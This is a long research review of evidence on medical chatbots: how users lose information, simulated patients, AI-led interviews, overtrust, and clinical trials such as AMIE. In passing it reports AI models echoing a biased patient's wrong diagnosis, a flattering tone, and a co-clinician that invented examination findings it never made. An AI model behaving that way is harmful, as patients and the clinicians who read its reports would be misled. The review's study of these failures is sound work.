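Developers often test a medical model on exam questions before they release it. Bean and colleagues checked whether such a test would have predicted their result. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions relevant to their scenarios, and the models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In all 30 pairings of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario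 right.

The models' high exam scores were largely unrelated to how participants did, so they did not show which models and conditions were safer. An exam question supplies the decisive facts and a short list of possible answers. The model does not have to get information from a confused person, and nobody has to understand its reply. Participants lost information at both of these steps.

Researchers can make a test more realistic by having a second AI play the patient. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o read each scenario, pretend to have no medical knowledge, consult one of the three models in everyday language and then answer the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

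The simulated patients were also far too uniform. Each pairing of a model with a scenario had ten simulated conversations, and in 26 of the 30 pairings the simulated patient chose the right level of care in either all ten or none. Real people given the same scenario varied much more. For a given model, when simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real users did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated patients' performance and that of real users.

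A likely reason is that GPT-4o describes the scenario more completely than a person would and does not overlook a condition mentioned in the reply. A newer model might imitate people better, especially if its developers gave it examples of real patients' messages. Until someone shows that, the result is a reason for caution about the tests in which Hua and colleagues used an AI patient to see whether models would discover a skipped insulin injection. It also limits what can be learned from the experiment that Fraile Navarro and colleagues have proposed, in which a script would answer the models' questions. That experiment could show whether a model asks for the decisive fact, but not whether a frightened person would give a useful answer or take in the advice that follows.

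### Old models and imaginary symptoms

Responding to the Oxford study, OpenAI said it had since retired the tested model and that its current models were much better at answering health questions. According to figures it gave the *New York Times*, ChatGPT had become roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. A good question could draw out some of the information that participants left out.

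Independent evidence supports part of OpenAI's reply. When Hua and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026, 8 of the 12 first replies included at least three questions relevant to urgency, even without an instruction to include them. But none of the three models' first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about chronic illness or regular medication. With the instruction, one did. The models were better at correcting dangerous plans. They did so in 8 of 9 cases without the instruction, for example when a patient meant to massage a leg that might contain a blood clot.

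The family doctor writing for Gavi answers the objection by citing studies in which newer systems still had problems with triage. Triage tests on written cases do find missed emergencies, but they usually have no human users, so they cannot show whether people now learn more of what a model knows. Bean and colleagues, more cautiously, treat their result as a lower bound on performance and say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between what a model knows and what its users learn.

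Newer models probably get more of the relevant facts from users, since they ask more questions. Whether users also take in more of the advice depends on how clearly the models present it. A model that ends with one plain recommendation should be easier to follow than one that mentions two or three conditions in passing. Even when given the full scenario, the models in the Oxford study chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would still often have sought the wrong level of care.

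The other main objection is that nobody in the experiment was ill. Ethan Goh, who leads ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, told the *New York Times* that people may use chatbots differently when the problem is their own. Participants received £2.25 and had little reason to worry about a wrong answer, whereas a person with a real haemorrhage would probably try harder. Participants also had no symptoms of their own to describe, so they could not answer if a chatbot asked about something that was not in the scenario.

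In another respect, the participants had an easier task than patients do, because the decisive facts were written out for them in plain language and they could reread them while they typed. A real patient has to notice that the headache began suddenly and think it worth mentioning. Bean and colleagues also chose common conditions with recognisable symptoms, and note that results might differ for rare or unusual ones. It is hard to say whether the experiment makes chatbots look worse or better than they are in ordinary use.

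### When the AI asks the questions

The SymptomAI study by Breda and colleagues avoids the problem of imaginary symptoms because the Fitbit users described their own symptoms. The study tested five versions of the agent, which differed in who led the conversation and when the agent gave its diagnoses.

| Version | How the conversation worked |
|---|---|
| Base | The user led, and the AI answered and listed possible diagnoses |
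| Fixed questions | The AI asked a set list in up to six turns, covering onset, location, severity and risk factors |
| Flexible questions | The AI covered the same subjects but could rephrase questions or drop irrelevant ones |
| Dynamic with live updates | The AI chose its own questions and revised its diagnoses at every turn |
| Dynamic with final output | The AI chose its own questions and gave its diagnoses only at the end |

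All four interviewing versions beat the base version. The participant's reported diagnosis was among the AI's top five in 77.5% of cases for the two versions that asked standard questions, and in 72.1% for the two that chose their own. The interviewing versions' average advantage was 27.57%. If that is a relative difference, the base version's top five included the reported diagnosis in about 59% of cases; if it is in percentage points, about 47%. The effect is large either way, and the interviews are the most likely explanation because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

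So the AI can recover much of what people leave out when they lead the conversation themselves. The study does not show that people would understand or act on the better diagnoses, because Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list, whereas the Oxford figure of under 34.5% describes what participants wrote afterwards. A closer comparison is the share of Oxford conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, which was 66% to 73%. The gap between the two studies is much smaller on this measure, though their cases and scoring differ.

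More than half of the drop in the Oxford experiment came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition, so asking users more questions at the start would not necessarily have prevented that part. Breda and colleagues instead attribute the drop largely to incomplete or misleading information from users. If they were right, interviewing users would prevent most of it.

People seem willing to answer questions before they get advice. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four small studies with 163 people in total. Participants valued an AI that asked for context, even if the answer came several turns later. In a randomised comparison, participants who did not know which AI they were using rated the one that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns. Google calls this system Wayfinding AI, and the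 two dynamic versions of SymptomAI are variants of it.

Similar questioning may help people prepare for an appointment, where a doctor can still correct mistakes. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 US adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two agents that guided them through the preparation in steps. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's circumstances, and rated medical safety as similarly high for all three. Users of the agents also more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, but they answered the survey right after the conversation, so their answers don't show whether the preparation helped at the appointment.

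### The comparison with doctors

Breda and colleagues also compared SymptomAI with doctors, using 517 of the conversations. For each one, two of three family physicians read the transcript with the AI's diagnoses blacked out, and each wrote a list of five diagnoses. The third physician ranked their lists and the AI's without knowing who had written them, then checked each list against the diagnosis the participant had reported.

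The physicians ranked the AI's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with a third expected by chance. The AI's lists were also more accurate. When only one of a pair of lists contained the reported diagnosis, it was the AI's about 72% of the time. The AI's advantage came from the difficult conversations. When the physicians were confident in their own lists, they and the AI did similarly well.

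This is a strong result for reading transcripts, but doctors do not usually work from transcripts alone. The physicians could not ask questions, examine anyone, open a medical record or look anything up, so they had to rely on the AI's questions. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that doctors might have gathered different information, but think the effect is small, because the AI also did better on the conversations that the physicians rated as most complete. Even in those cases, a doctor would normally have seen the patient. The result therefore supports using an AI to interpret a history, but is weaker evidence for replacing the appointment.

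The diagnoses used to judge the agent's accuracy are also uncertain, because some participants may have misremembered theirs or reported an old one. Some participants had already been diagnosed when they used the agent. A person who has had gout for years knows its symptoms and will probably describe them more clearly than someone whose toe began to hurt that morning. The accuracy figures may therefore be too high for people with a new problem.

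The 9% of participants who reported a usable diagnosis were fairly similar to the rest in age, sex and type of illness, although 77% were women. The AI did nearly as well, at 72.6%, on symptom reports from 1,509 people in a general US survey panel. However, those people had filled in a structured questionnaire after their illness, and the researchers rearranged their answers to look like a chat, so this check does not test how well the AI interviews people.

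A more serious problem is that the accuracy figures left out anyone who had no diagnosis to report. Participants who had not yet seen a provider received one reminder, two weeks later. If the AI reassured someone with a dangerous condition and that person stayed at home, the case would not have been counted. Slow diagnoses would have been missed too. The tired man with low iron might wait longer than two weeks for a gastroenterologist, and until then he could report only anaemia.

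Breda and colleagues asked the physicians to rate the potential harm of each conversation, but their main measure was whether the right diagnosis appeared in a list of five. They did not test whether the AI told people how urgently to seek care, or track what happened to them. If a patient has a blood clot, a list that puts a muscle strain first and a clot fourth counts as correct, even if the patient reads only the first item and does not seek care. The Oxford models named relevant conditions far more reliably than they chose the right level of care, which suggests that one skill is a poor measure of the other.

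### Repeating the Oxford design

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with 2026 models. The closest follow-up is a larger trial in China, which ended in July 2025. It was planned to include 6,360 participants and 48 written cases, according to a registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025), a website about clinical trials. Each participant was to guess the diagnosis and the urgency without help, then look the case up with either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, and answer again. The record, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

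The Chinese design improves on the Oxford one in two ways. Because everyone answers twice, the researchers can see whether using a chatbot leads people to correct wrong answers or abandon right ones. The researchers also gave the same cases to 33 experienced general physicians, so they can compare chatbot users with doctors as well as with search engine users.

One of the exclusion rules could favour the chatbot, however. The researchers exclude anyone in the search group who finishes in under three minutes, but anyone in the chatbot group who finishes in under six. The difference may reflect that chatting takes longer than searching, but the six-minute rule also removes people who ask the chatbot one hasty question and accept the first reply, who are among the users most likely to miss a warning at the end of that reply.

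## Whether people trust and follow the advice too readily

People overrely on a chatbot when they follow its advice further than its accuracy justifies. Critics who think this is common claim that people cannot tell good AI advice from bad, that they act on the advice, and that they skip or delay care because of it. Experiments suggest that people notice many crude errors but often miss plausible ones. In a large trial in China, a chatbot's advice changed what doctors prescribed. The evidence for skipped care comes mainly from surveys, which cannot show how many of the skipped visits were necessary.

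### Whether people can spot bad advice

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025) uses 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, an online medical service, and the doctors' answers to them. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer the same questions, and four physicians rated its answers for accuracy. The researchers classed 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

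The team then ran three experiments with about 100 members of the public in each. Every participant saw ten questions, each with one answer. In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, though they felt fairly confident. In another, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

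| Average rating | Doctor's answer | High-accuracy AI answer | Low-accuracy AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would then seek medical care (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and only slightly below the AI's more accurate ones. In one example, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drain. GPT-3 said surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader without medical knowledge has little reason to prefer one answer to the other.

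However, an answer counted as "low accuracy" even if three physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate and the fourth said "yes". The physicians also knew that they were rating an AI. Six others who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been as good as the doctors', in which case the participants were less gullible than the study's title implies. The participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient, and GPT-3 is now a very old model.

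People did much better in a later experiment. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges between a patient and a chatbot, ten with accurate advice and five with inaccurate advice. Participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate 75% of the time, and that the inaccurate advice was accurate 23% of the time. Inaccurate advice about heartburn was accepted least often, by 11% of participants. But 27% accepted inaccurate advice about chest pain and 36% accepted it about a headache with disturbed vision, and both symptoms can signal an emergency.

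The two experiments used different kinds of error, which may explain why their results differed. Shekar and colleagues used mistakes that GPT-3 had made while trying to answer correctly. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI to write inaccurate advice, which may have produced cruder errors. No clinician checked which of their exchanges were accurate. Neither team tested whether people notice a missing step, although omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

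Warnings may not help much. Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers, such as a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor, had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. A tentative tone made little difference because participants thought the chatbot sounded confident anyway. In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, labeling the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help did not significantly change how much participants trusted the low-accuracy answers.

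Surveys differ on how much people trust these tools. In KFF's poll from early 2026, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults in late 2025 and found that only 33% of recent users trusted the health information they got from AI, and only 4% trusted it strongly (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). Gallup's figure may be lower partly because its survey offered a neutral answer, which another third chose.

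People may be growing more confident that they can tell whether information from a chatbot is true. In a 2024 KFF poll, 56% of adults, and half of those who used AI, were not confident that they could. By mid-2026, most AI users in another KFF poll were confident. Chatbots have improved in the meantime, but the experiments give users little reason for this confidence.

### How an assistant can confirm a patient's own mistake

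Bad advice is harder to recognise when the patient already believes it. Suppose the tired man with low iron has decided before seeing any doctor that his problem is stress. He writes at length about his job and poor sleep, and mentions his breathlessness only in passing. The assistant gives most weight to what he has emphasised and suggests that overwork is a likely cause. He takes this as a second opinion, although the assistant has largely repeated his own.

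*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested how easily a biased patient can mislead a model, using 1,273 exam cases from MedQA. GPT-4o mini played the patient and talked to each of six models for three rounds, and the model then had to choose one of four answers to the exam question. In the standard version, the patient described the case without favouring any explanation. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, emphasised the facts that fitted it and played down the rest.

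The biased patient lowered the accuracy of every model. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 72.8% to 65.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

More than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were going along with the patient, but it is weak evidence on its own. Each question had three wrong answers, so a third of random errors would match anyway, and the researchers had chosen the most misleading wrong answer for the patient to believe. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, because the same models did well on the same cases when the patient had no theory.

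Instructing the models to watch for bias helped only a little, and not consistently. Giving the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, and letting it choose the answer worked better, raising accuracy by about 10 to 39 percentage points for most of the models. Some of the gain may have come from o1-mini being better at exam questions, but the gain also suggests that the conversations often still contained the facts needed for the right answer.

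Today's leading assistants can reason before they answer, so they may resist a mistaken patient better than these models did. But the weakness had not disappeared by early 2026. In the triage test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, misleading remarks made Claude Opus 4.6, running without extended reasoning, much less likely to send a man with diabetes to hospital. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated patient who never doubts the wrong diagnosis is an extreme case. Their study also had no human participants, so it cannot show whether a real patient becomes more certain after the model agrees.

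Chatbots' agreement with users may also make bad advice more popular. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, of whom 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, but the survey's investigators caution that this may reflect the models' flattering tone rather than the quality of the advice. Most of these users (63.3%) had told nobody that they were consulting a chatbot, so nobody else could correct a mistake.

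### What people do with the advice

Many people say they act on what a chatbot tells them. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. About half of these 63 said they had followed the advice, and only about a fifth said they had checked it against another source. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The percentages are rough because so few respondents had used a chatbot, and the survey did not establish whether the advice was right.

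Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial at a hospital in Sichuan, China, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran for a month from June 2025 and covered 11,666 completed visits to 117 doctors. Patients there book directly with a specialist, without seeing a generalist first, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. For each online booking, usually made a day ahead, the system randomly determined whether to send the patient a link to a health chatbot built on a large language model. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had received the link.

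The chatbot usually attached cautions to medicines but rarely to diagnostic tests. It included a caution in 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 94.5% of its mentions of them. Patients seldom raised these subjects themselves. They mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, but the chatbot discussed them in 58% of its replies.

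Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to face a lawsuit over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary scan. They sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time. For medicines, the share ranged from 10% to 56%, so caution about drugs seems to depend on the developer's choices as well as the medical evidence.

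The doctors' decisions moved in the same direction as the chatbot's advice.

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of offering the link | Estimated effect of using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription (87% of visits overall) | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test (23% of visits overall) | +2.7 points | +16 points |

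To estimate the effect of using the chatbot, the researchers essentially divided the effect of offering the link by the 17% take-up. This assumes that the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it. The resulting estimates are surprisingly large, given that users sent only about 1.2 messages per visit on average. The estimates for offering the link are more reliable because they come directly from the random assignment.

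The changes occurred mostly among doctors who had told the researchers they were open to what patients learn elsewhere. Of the chatbot users who answered a patient survey, 81% said they had told their doctor about it. Patients therefore probably passed on the advice, and receptive doctors accommodated them.

This is good evidence that chatbot advice influences care, but not that patients relied on it too much. Chen and colleagues did not judge whether the advice was right for each patient. Antibiotic overprescribing is well documented in China, so some prescriptions patients avoided were probably unnecessary, but others may have been for drugs they needed. Total spending did not change significantly because patients spent less on medicines and somewhat more on tests.

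The trial also offers some evidence on whether people who consult a chatbot then skip their appointment. Patients who received the link were about as likely to attend as those who did not. But so few patients used the chatbot that a small effect would have been hard to detect. If using it had led 3 in every 100 users to miss their appointment, the no-show rate in the group offered the link would have risen by only half a percentage point. These patients had also already decided to see a doctor, so the trial cannot show what happens when people ask a chatbot before they book.

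Access to the chatbot seemed to make patients less deferential to their doctors. In the survey after the visit, 84.5% of those offered the link said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. Yet both groups bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests at similar rates, according to hospital records. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and fewer responded in the chatbot group, so the difference in intentions may partly reflect who replied. Some patients may also have said they would not follow the advice fully and then followed it anyway.

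Chen and colleagues tracked the same patients' visits between October and December 2025, when the links no longer worked. Prescribing had returned to normal, but visits by patients from the chatbot group were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. The result is marginally significant. If it is real, patients may have kept asking for tests or gone on to use other chatbots.

### How many people skip care

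In KFF's poll, 32% of US adults had used AI for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was that they wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Many of them may still have gone to a doctor, and their answer does not show that they let a chatbot decide. Asked more directly, 16% of all adults said they had used AI to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem.

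Among those who asked about mental health, 58% did not see a professional afterwards, compared with 42% of those who asked about physical health. Young people were particularly likely not to follow up. Of all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without seeing a professional afterwards, so more than half of these young users did not follow up. These figures have margins of error of at least 6 percentage points, and they include people who only wanted to know what a word on a test result meant.

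In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, which asked about skipped care more directly, 14% of recent users said that information or advice from AI had led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen." West Health's press release *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) converts this into 14 million adults. That total would require about 100 million recent users, but the release puts the number of adults who have used AI for health at just over 66 million. Applying 14% to 66 million gives about 9 million, and the percentage is a safer guide than either total.

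People can report reasonably well that they planned to see a doctor and changed their minds after using a chatbot. They are less able to tell whether they would really have gone or whether the chatbot was the reason, and they usually cannot know whether the visit was necessary. Someone whom a chatbot correctly told to rest a strained muscle and someone whom it wrongly told to rest a leg with a blood clot would both report skipping a visit. Both might be pleased with the result when surveyed, and the survey would not include anyone who had died from a clot.

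In the same survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Because this figure relies on users' own judgment, it leaves out any unsafe advice they didn't recognize and may include some sound advice. To measure harm from skipped visits, researchers would need to link users' conversations to their medical records and see who later turned out to be seriously ill.

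### People who had no visit to skip, and visits that AI prompts

Some of these people turn to AI because they lack access to care. In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, and 16% because they could not reach a provider. The share who could not pay was 32% among adults with household incomes below $24,000 and 2% among those with incomes of $180,000 or more. Others were short of time. An assistant school principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week told PBS that she uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment.

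Lack of access probably explains why some of the people in KFF's poll did not follow up. It explains less of Gallup's 14%, because Gallup asked about providers people would otherwise have seen. But a person who could barely afford a visit might still have answered yes, and saving the money might have been sensible if the problem was minor.

AI may also lead people to see doctors they would not otherwise have seen. This is plausible because many models recommended an appointment too readily in the triage tests. West Health reports that 22% of recent users thought AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, and 46% felt more confident talking to a provider. But it does not report how many people saw a provider only because of AI, so we can't compare their number with the 14% who skipped a visit.

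In a study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Cheng (2026) on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, patients who used an AI symptom checker were afterwards less uncertain about what to do and used healthcare more appropriately. This supports defenders of AI health advice, though a general chatbot may handle such decisions differently from a purpose-built symptom checker.

In the survey of young Americans that Kahlon and colleagues describe, the odds of having discussed mental health with a doctor in the previous six months were 1.89 times as high for those who had asked a chatbot about it as for non-users. Chatbots may have encouraged some of them to see a doctor, but people in distress are likely to try several kinds of help at once, and some may have seen a doctor before they asked a chatbot.

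The Sichuan trial avoids this problem because it randomly assigned who received the chatbot. In the two weeks after their appointment, patients offered the link were about 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital, but this difference was only marginally significant and did not hold up under a stricter analysis. Between October and December, the two groups visited at similar rates, so a single offer of a chatbot before an appointment did not noticeably change how often patients came in over the following months.

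## Studies in clinics where a clinician stayed involved

The Sichuan trial showed that a chatbot can change what doctors prescribe, but the researchers did not check whether its advice was right. Other teams have checked an AI's work in clinics and simulated consultations, with mostly good results. At a practice in Boston, physicians watched an AI talk to 100 patients before their appointments and never had to stop a conversation. But 100 conversations are too few to rule out a failure rate of 3%, and the practice had already screened out emergencies. In Kenya, an AI that checked clinicians' work improved their notes and treatment plans, but there was no measurable benefit to patients.

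### AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a text chatbot that takes a patient's history and suggests diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults used it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. These appointments are for new problems that need prompt attention but are not emergencies. AMIE did not replace the doctor or anyone else.

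Like the agents that interviewed Fitbit users in the study by Breda and colleagues, AMIE led the conversation. It chose questions to narrow its working list of diagnoses, summarised what it had understood so the patient could correct it, then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

One of seven physicians watched each conversation live on a shared screen. The physicians had instructions to step in if someone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, if the AI caused the patient significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After each conversation, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

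The practice's triage staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Two people got through this screening because the reason recorded for their appointment was not what they really wanted to discuss. The researchers excluded them when one raised a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, but a consumer chatbot would have had to respond to both.

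The physicians did not stop any of the 100 conversations, but they spoke up three times, giving help that someone using AMIE alone would not have had. In one case, a physician asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In another, a physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, a physician corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

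Ninety-eight patients went on to their appointments. Of the remaining two, one had recovered and the other was outside Massachusetts, so state law did not allow her telehealth visit. Both later saw their own doctor, and neither was harmed by missing the appointment.

Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and first in 56%, so a patient who remembered only the first suggestion would have had the wrong diagnosis in mind in the other 44%.

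In 52 of the cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it was based on a clinician's judgement. The doctors could read AMIE's list before the visit, so some of the agreement may be due to its influence on them. This cannot fully explain the agreement, because AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed.

AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, covering tests, treatment and follow-up, which the researchers kept from patients and doctors. Physicians compared AMIE's plans with the doctors' without knowing who had written each one. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

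This comparison somewhat favoured the doctors, who could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript. AMIE had only the text conversation, which may be why it suggested more diagnoses and costlier tests. But finding no difference among 98 patients does not prove that the plans were equally safe. Nobody acted on AMIE's plans, so the study shows only how reviewers judged them, not how they would have affected patients.

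Doctors returned 44 surveys about visits for which they had read the transcripts. In 75% of the surveys they described the preparation as helpful, and in 57% they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In one, the doctor described it as somewhat harmful. Some of the supervising physicians worried that doctors would fix on a diagnosis because AMIE had suggested it.

The study had no comparison group. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it therefore cannot show whether patients did better with AMIE than they would have with the usual appointment alone. Google's parent company funded the study, and many of the researchers work there.

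### What zero stops in 100 conversations can prove

If 3% of AMIE's conversations were dangerous enough to stop, the chance that 100 in a row needed no stop would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. A run of 100 without a stop is therefore unlikely but possible at a true rate of 3%, and less likely at higher rates. Statisticians conventionally treat a rate as ruled out when the chance of the observed result falls below 5%.

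If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three.

| Conversations without a stop | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

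The true rate may well be far below 3%, but 100 conversations are too few to establish that. A rate of 3% would mean 30,000 dangerous conversations in every million. Ruling out a rate of even 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations with no stops, or about 4,700 with one.

The first row matters because AMIE changed halfway through the study. After 50 conversations its responses had become slow, so the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a minimal loss of performance. Each version therefore has a clean record of only about 50 conversations, which is compatible with a rate of up to 6%.

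The result also depends on what counts as a failure. If the two remarks about emergencies were interventions that the patients needed, the failure count is 2 in 100, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. The physicians could stop a conversation only for a danger they noticed, and omissions, the most common kind of severe error in NOHARM, are easy to miss during a conversation.

The rule of three applies only to patients like those in the study. None of them was sent to emergency care, so the study sets no upper limit on how often AMIE would miss an emergency. If 2% of people with a new symptom have an emergency, as in the earlier worked example, 3,000 unscreened consultations would include about 60. Even if AMIE recognised all 60, its true under-triage rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 emergencies without a miss, or about 15,000 consultations.

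### A consultation by voice and video

Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested Google's "AI co-clinician", which talks to patients on a video call and, unlike AMIE, can see and hear them. One part of the system handles the conversation, while a second tracks the possible diagnoses and directs the first to ask about a symptom or guide the patient through an examination.

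In this simulated test, the co-clinician replaced the doctor, despite its name. Ten internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training, played the patients. They acted out 20 scripted cases in 120 encounters between October 2025 and February 2026. Each of four "doctors" handled 30 encounters: the co-clinician, a version without its planning component, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and a group of three experienced primary care physicians.

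The residents also graded each encounter right after it ended. They did not know which AI system they had talked to, but they knew when they were talking to a physician, which may have affected their scores. The table shows average scores on checklists written for each case.

| Skill | Physicians | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 91.7% | 91.7% | 55.0% |
| Finding red flags | 86.7% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
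| Physical examination | 73.2% | 51.5% | 17.8% |

Overall, the physicians did at least as well as the co-clinician in every area. When the researchers compared each skill in each scenario separately, the physicians did better in 72 of 140 comparisons, the co-clinician did better in 19, and they tied in 49. GPT-Realtime did much worse than either. It dates from August 2025 and could look only at still images from the video, so newer voice assistants may do better.

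Some of the co-clinician's examinations were impressive. It noticed that a patient with asthma was using an inhaler incorrectly and taught the patient the right technique. It also asked a patient to press below the ribs on the right side while breathing in, and the pain this caused suggested a gallbladder problem.

The system's mistakes included asking a patient to "follow my finger" and failing to screen properly for self-harm in a case of depression. It sometimes reported findings from an examination that never took place, including sounds that a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion", because the system fills in findings that would be expected with the suspected illness. Patients would have trouble recognising an invented finding, and a doctor who read it later might think it was real.

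The checklists may have been too strict in one respect. In a case of unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition, the co-clinician repeatedly ended the conversation early and insisted that the patient go to an emergency room. It lost marks for not saying which tests should follow, but a patient at home with chest pain has little use for a list of hospital tests, so the short answer was arguably better.

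The co-clinician also sounded equally professional whether or not it was asking the right questions. The physicians spoke less fluently when they were less sure of a condition, which gives a patient at least a hint of their uncertainty. One participant in the Oxford experiment relied on this kind of cue when remarking that the AI seemed confident.

Real patients would probably be harder to deal with than the residents who played patients, because the residents knew the medical vocabulary and could follow examination instructions precisely. On the other hand, the physicians knew they were being compared with AI and may have been more careful than usual. Every script described a real illness, so the study cannot show whether the co-clinician would recognise a complaint that needs no treatment.

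### Preparing for an appointment

Suggesting questions for a patient to ask the doctor is less risky than diagnosing. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, a trial that ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026, tested AI for this task. As in the AMIE study, patients talked to the AI before they saw the clinician, but no physician watched the conversations. A third of the conversations were about an upcoming visit to a specialist.

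The researchers analysed 866 conversations with 802 adults. All three chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions, so any difference in quality comes from the instructions. Clinicians later reviewed 272 of the conversations and rated every step of the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of those with the chatbots that guided users, compared with 50.6% of those with the chatbot given minimal instructions.

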